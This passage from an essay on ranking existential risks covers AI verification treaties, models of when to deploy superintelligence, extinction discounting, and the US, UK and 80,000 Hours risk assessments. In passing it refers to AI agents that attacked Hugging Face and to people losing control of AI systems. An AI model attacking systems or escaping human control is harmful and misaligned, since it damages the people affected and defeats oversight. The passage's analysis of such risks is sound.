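Investing the money and giving it away later looks less promising. At a 3% real return, $10 million would grow to about $14.3 million by 2038, but there would be an even chance that transformative AI had arrived by then. If the money is useless afterwards, its expected value is $7.1 million. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the foundation learned enough by 2038 to achieve at least 1.4 times as much with each dollar.

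### Context work that is fast enough

Relations between states can change much faster than the climate. After Russia invaded Ukraine, people called for a no-fly zone that could have put American and Russian forces into direct combat. Relations can also improve quickly, but the improvement may not last. Ord had expected people to unite against a clear common danger, but during Covid-19 they did so for only a few months before the response became polarised.

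An agreement between the United States and China could make superintelligence safer by removing a reason to hurry. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that the two countries might eventually agree not to build superintelligence, as more capable systems make the danger clearer. The main obstacle is checking that each side keeps its promise. Chips could report their location, inspectors could visit data centres, or both countries could destroy equal amounts of computing capacity.

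Ord's precedent for AI verification is a Cold War agreement to reduce nuclear bombers. Each side sawed bombers in half and left the pieces on runways, where the other's spy planes could see them. He thinks that people found this solution only after working on the problem for a long time, and that many who now dismiss verification for AI have spent less than a day on it.

The foundation can't make the United States and China trust each other, but it could pay people to work out the details of verification now, so that governments have a plan ready when they want one. That work would help if superintelligence arrived in five years, and it would still be useful if superintelligence took twenty, provided the plan didn't depend too heavily on today's leaders and technology. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States will be in its third presidential term from now, and different companies may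 be leading in AI.

This kind of work is open to Clare's objection that preventing great-power conflict is hard. But it is much more likely than emissions cuts to affect the conditions in which people build superintelligence.

### Whether an early superintelligence would be safer

If superintelligence goes well, it might deal with the other dangers itself. Bostrom suggests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that an aligned superintelligence could help governments avoid war and counter new biological weapons. If it removed the pandemic risk in the worked example, late work on strain would be worth nothing.

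That seems to be a reason to hurry, since every year of waiting adds to the state risks. But hurrying leaves less time to make the step itself safe. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, works out how to balance the two. Let r be the yearly risk of extinction from everything else, p the risk from deploying superintelligence now, and g the proportion by which safety research reduces p each year. Waiting a little longer gains g × p a year in a safer deployment and loses r × (1 − p) a year, because humanity might die out before a deployment that would have succeeded. The best time to deploy is when the gain has fallen to equal the loss:

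p = r ÷ (r + g)

If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and safety improvements cut the risk from deploying superintelligence by 10% a year, humanity should deploy it when that risk has fallen to about 1%. If the risk starts at 10%, that takes about 23 years. Deploying immediately would carry a 10% chance of extinction, compared with about 3% in total for waiting, of which just over 2 points would come from other dangers during the wait.

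This gives Torres's argument a form it did not have in 2016. If strain doubled the background risk to 0.2% a year, the best time to deploy would come about seven years sooner, when deployment carried a 2% risk. Lower background risk makes it reasonable to wait longer for safety research. Work on context risks is therefore worth more than its direct effect on the other dangers, provided that people would use the extra time and that the work takes effect before deployment.

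Binder also warns that governments may care more about their own survival than humanity's. By the same formula, a government that saw a 1% chance each year of its own destruction would deploy superintelligence once the risk fell to about 9%. A new safety technique that lowered the risk from 12% to 8% could then do harm, because that government would deploy at once although humanity would do better to wait. Easing tension between states would make such a decision less likely.

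Bostrom (2026) accepts far greater risks because he considers only people alive now. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they might have 1,400. Deploying it immediately would increase their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If it extended their remaining lives to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

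When Bostrom allows for safety research, it is often better to wait, but usually for less than ten years. For many of the values he tries, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and says he finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

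A funder who cares about distant generations has much less reason to hurry. This funder also cares about the people who die of old age during a delay, but cares far more about a small increase in the chance of extinction. In his earlier book, Bostrom judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of one of the book's chapters. On that view, faster progress in computer hardware was mostly bad.

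### Why danger can discourage long-term investment

People who expect extinction have less reason to invest in a future they may not see. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show how this could stop a society from protecting itself. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying individually, and M the yearly chance of human extinction. A selfish person values a benefit t years away at

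value today = benefit × (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t

Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can ignore m, their own risk of death, if the population is stable, because their descendants will enjoy the benefits they miss. They must still discount for M, the risk of extinction, which would kill their descendants too. If M is 0.1% a year, a benefit worth 100 in 50 years is worth 95 today. If M is 2% a year, it is worth 36.

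A society that becomes more worried about extinction may therefore invest less in preventing it, which makes extinction even more likely. Growiec and Prettner give one exception. People who believe a particular project will lower the risk can both approve it and become more patient. These results come from a model, so they aren't evidence that frightened people actually save less or vote against prevention.

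The model also treats extinction as a state risk that stays the same every year, so the higher that annual risk is, the less we gain by preventing a separate, one-off risk today. If the annual risk is 0.1%, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and preventing a one-off 1% risk saves about 10 expected years. If the annual risk is 2%, humanity can expect to last only 50 years, and preventing the same 1% risk saves half a year.

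If superintelligence is instead a step risk, where the transition is very dangerous but humanity is safe afterwards, the long future that follows is a strong reason to spend money on making the transition safer. The danger still reduces the value of investments that pay off only after the transition, including most emissions cuts. The 1.76 hundredths of a point in the worked example already allows for the 12% chance that nobody survives to benefit, so the foundation would count this loss twice if it subtracted it again.

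## How governments and career advisers rank the risks

Governments and career advisers have to set priorities before anyone has settled how likely these catastrophes are. The US government, the British government and 80,000 Hours set theirs in different ways, and each gives climate change a different place.

### The US assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. Their agencies commissioned the assessment from RAND, a US policy research organisation. The Department of Homeland Security published it at the end of October 2024, according to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024).

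RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Congress chose the list, but it wrote "emerging technologies", which the researchers took to mean AI and synthetic biology. They searched for research published between January 2013 and September 2023, so their findings on AI rest on work done well before the agents that attacked Hugging Face existed.

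They asked how each danger could lead to a catastrophe, what harm that would do, how good the evidence is, and what people could do about the danger. They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. Counting only deaths would miss a disaster that killed relatively few people but brought society to a halt.

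The researchers do not rank the six dangers, and they give two reasons for not making probabilities central. Evidence is too sparse for several of the dangers, and the dangers arise from such different processes that comparing their probabilities would hide more than it revealed. Sparse evidence is a good reason to distrust any particular number. The argument about different processes is less helpful to a funder, who has to compare unlike dangers anyway.

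They could estimate how often events happen for only two of the six. The last column below converts their averages into chances over the 30 years that the law specifies:

| Event | Average time between events | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Impact by a 30-metre object (destroys a city) | 100 years | 26% |
| Impact by a 300-metre object (devastates a country) | 100,000 years | 1 in 3,300 |
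| Impact by a 3 km object (global devastation) | 10 million years | 1 in 330,000 |
| Volcanic supereruption | 15,000 years | 1 in 500 |

The impact figures are long-run averages, so they aren't adjusted for the large asteroids that astronomers have already ruled out. Even without that adjustment, a supereruption is more than 600 times as likely as an impact by a 3 km object. But a funder also needs to know how likely each event is to cause an existential catastrophe. At one supereruption every 15,000 years, the chance of one in a century is about 0.7%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes then implies that about 1.5% of supereruptions would cause an existential catastrophe. Geology can support the 0.7% figure much better than the 1.5% figure.

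Estimates for the other dangers are vaguer or missing. Willis and colleagues found estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that ranged from negligible to over 80%, too wide to be useful for ranking. They put the chance of more than 4°C of warming below 1%, whereas Halstead put the chance of 4°C at about 5%. Their 30-year horizon may explain some of the gap, since much of the warming would come later. Willis and colleagues give no overall probability for a severe pandemic and call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain".

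### Its findings on asteroids and AI

Willis and colleagues expect the risk from asteroids and comets to stay the same or fall over the next decade because of better detection. Defences against comets are weaker because most planetary defence work concentrates on asteroids.

The assessment of AI begins with its effects on other dangers. AI could help terrorists or governments cause a pandemic, and reliance on it could make nuclear war more likely. It could also destabilise economies and governments, or lead to human disempowerment. There is little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling on any of this. The researchers list the risk from AI as increasing in their table of trends, but warn in the text that they can't judge the size of the change with any confidence.

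They found technical or logistical ways to reduce every danger except catastrophic risk from AI, for which they rely on governance and research. Their options for AI include pausing development until safety protocols are in place. They left the entry for recovering from an AI catastrophe blank because nobody knows what would need repairing.

The researchers plotted the risks by quality of evidence and geographic extent of harm instead of ranking them. Governments can plan for small asteroids and stronger hurricanes with existing emergency systems because these risks are regional and well understood. For unaligned AI and extreme climate change, which are global and poorly understood, the researchers recommend more research, international cooperation, and exercises that test plans against many scenarios.

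That advice is sensible for choosing what kind of work to do on each danger, but not for deciding how much to spend. A danger may be poorly understood because few people have studied it, in which case the next dollar of research could be unusually valuable. Willis and colleagues also warn that low confidence in an estimate doesn't mean the probability is low.

### How the US assessment handles context

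The chapters on individual dangers focus on direct effects. Willis and colleagues wait until the last chapter to discuss four things that affect all six dangers: technological change, weak or uncoordinated governance, failures of human development, and the way the dangers affect one another. The first three are risk factors in Ord's sense, although technological change can also be a security factor.

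The researchers even make a version of Torres's asteroid argument. They expect planetary defence to suffer if an earlier catastrophe has weakened society, but their examples are a severe pandemic and a nuclear war, not climate change. Elsewhere, they say warming could spread diseases to new regions. They also suggest that the shock of a very large impact could set off a supervolcano.

The researchers don't quantify any of these interactions, and they have low confidence in what is known about the indirect routes to collapse or extinction. Context does influence their advice. They recommend a portfolio that favours measures useful against several dangers, such as civil defence and stronger public institutions. But a reader can't tell from the assessment whether $10 million would do more good spent on those measures or on the asteroid search.

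The law also requires officials to turn the assessment into a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe and add that strategy to federal emergency plans. Under the U.S. Code, FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year of its addition to the plans, so delaying the strategy also delays the exercise. It isn't clear whether officials have completed either step.

### Britain's separate lists for sudden and slow dangers

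The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* covers acute risks, distinct events that would call for an emergency response. They include a conventional attack on the UK mainland and a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve Britain or its allies. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case and score its likelihood and its impact from 1 to 5. They judge the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, and of deliberate attacks over two.

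These scores help emergency planners compare floods with power cuts, but they can't distinguish among the largest or rarest disasters. The top impact score for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people in Britain would score the same as one that killed all 8 billion people on Earth.

The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 0.2%. If Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics were spread evenly over the century, it would come to about 0.17% in any five years and get the same likelihood score as his estimate for asteroids and comets, which is more than 30,000 times smaller. His estimate for AI would come to about 0.5% and score one point higher.

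The UK Government lists slow pressures separately in its *Chronic risks analysis*, published in July 2025, which is the country's first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks. It identifies 26 risks, ranging from organised crime to reliance on global supply chains, under seven themes: security, technology and cybersecurity, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. Torres's two context risks would fit under the environment, and tension between great powers would fit under geopolitics.

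Splitting the lists makes practical sense. A likelihood score suits an event that may or may not happen within five years, but climate change is already happening, so scoring its likelihood at 100% doesn't help officials decide how much to worry about it. The two kinds of danger also need different responses. Emergency services can rehearse for a flood, but slowing the warming that makes floods worse takes decades of energy and planning policy. With a single list, ministers might keep putting off the slow problems to deal with more urgent ones.

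This split makes it easy for officials to miss how much one chronic problem adds to many sudden dangers. Suppose the register contained ten equally harmful risks, each with a 2% chance of happening within five years, and a single chronic problem was responsible for a fifth of the chance of every one. Eliminating any one of the ten would prevent 0.02 expected disasters, while eliminating the chronic problem would prevent 0.04. The chronic problem therefore contributes the most by Ord's measure, but someone who read only the register would see just the ten equal risks.

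The UK Government intends policymakers to use the two documents together, partly to understand how current pressures could lead to future emergencies, but someone still has to make the comparison. After a public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19, the Cabinet Office and other departments revised the arrangements for managing each catastrophic risk. The UK Government (2025) explains that issues now go to a ministerial committee, the National Security Council (Resilience), for a collective decision. That committee is better placed than any single department to notice when one slow problem is worsening emergencies that several departments manage.

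### The 80,000 Hours ranking

Unlike the two governments, 80,000 Hours tries to find where extra effort would do the most good. It puts risks from advanced AI first, including people losing control of AI systems and dictators using AI to concentrate power. It ranks pandemics and great-power war below AI.

In 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its most pressing problems and placed it alongside global health, though it said it wasn't confident in its ranking of global problems (*Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*). In 2025, it replaced separate categories with a more unified ranking (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*).

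Climate change ranks below AI and pandemics mainly because 80,000 Hours thinks it is much less likely to end civilisation and because many people already work on it. The difference in spending is large enough to outweigh almost any difference in solvability. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, which describes an older version of the method, suggests that doubling resources might reduce the damage from an easy problem by 10–100% but solve only 1% of a hard one.

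With those figures, the easiest problem is 100 times as solvable as the hardest. But the world spends about 640 times as much on climate change as on preventing catastrophic pandemics, according to figures in 80,000 Hours' climate article. Even if the two problems were equally large, and doubling spending would solve all of climate change but only 1% of the pandemic problem, an extra dollar would do about six times as much good if spent on pandemics. Climate work as a whole could rank higher only if the effects of climate change, including the indirect ones, were much larger than those of pandemics, though neglected climate projects might rank higher anyway.

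It is hard to measure how neglected AI risk is. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and its current list of problems says that fewer than 10,000 work to reduce all the risks from AI. One more person increases a field of 1,000 by 0.1% and a field of 10,000 by 0.01%. If each doubling of the field does the same amount of good, the way the field is defined could change the estimated value of a new recruit tenfold.

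### AI in the place Torres gave to climate change

80,000 Hours puts AI first partly because AI might affect every other problem on its list. Torres made a similar argument for putting climate change first, since it would shape how people faced other threats. The argument is stronger for AI because AI could also be a very large direct threat, and because 80,000 Hours thinks it could cause serious problems soon.

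It has a similar weakness, though, because AI could reduce other risks as well as increase them. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who care most about another problem should look for ways to use AI to reduce it. This is a better use of the argument than assuming that all AI safety work helps with every problem.

80,000 Hours has a separate article on great-power war, so a risk factor can appear alongside the dangers it worsens. War ranks below AI partly because, as Clare argued, it is much less neglected and probably harder to reduce.

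In 2025, 80,000 Hours stopped ranking more general ways of improving the world's chances, such as improving how institutions make decisions. It removed these "meta" problems because mixing them with specific ones caused confusion and made comparison harder, but it still considers them very important. Better institutions would be a security factor against almost every danger, so a reader who looked only at the ranking would miss an option that might compete with several of its entries.

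The ranking also relies on more judgement than its three factors might suggest. According to a statement quoted in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, the organisation regularly surveys specialists and general advisers "who share our values", and one person gathers the views and settles the organisation's position. Shared values make the answers easier to combine, but they also make agreement weaker evidence than it would be among people who disagree about, say, how much future generations matter.

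### The three approaches compared

| | US assessment | British lists | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 30 years, with trends for the next decade | Two or five years for sudden events; longer for chronic risks | No fixed limit; includes future generations |
| Worst outcome considered | Human extinction | The register's top score for deaths starts at just over 1,000 | Extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential |
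| Does cost affect the order? | No, because there is no order | No, the register scores only likelihood and impact | Yes, through neglectedness and solvability |
| Can a context risk come first? | No, because there is no order | Not in the register; chronic risks are on a separate list | Yes, if its total effect is large enough for the effort it already receives |

The time horizon of a risk ranking affects which dangers rank highest. A ranking that looks only five years ahead gives officials almost no reason to cut emissions, because most of the benefits come much later.

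Cost explains much of the remaining disagreement. A government can reasonably put a pandemic near the top of its risk register even when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, because the register is meant to show what the country must be ready for. The foundation has no such duty, so it can leave a large danger to the government and spend its $10 million on a small, neglected part of the problem.
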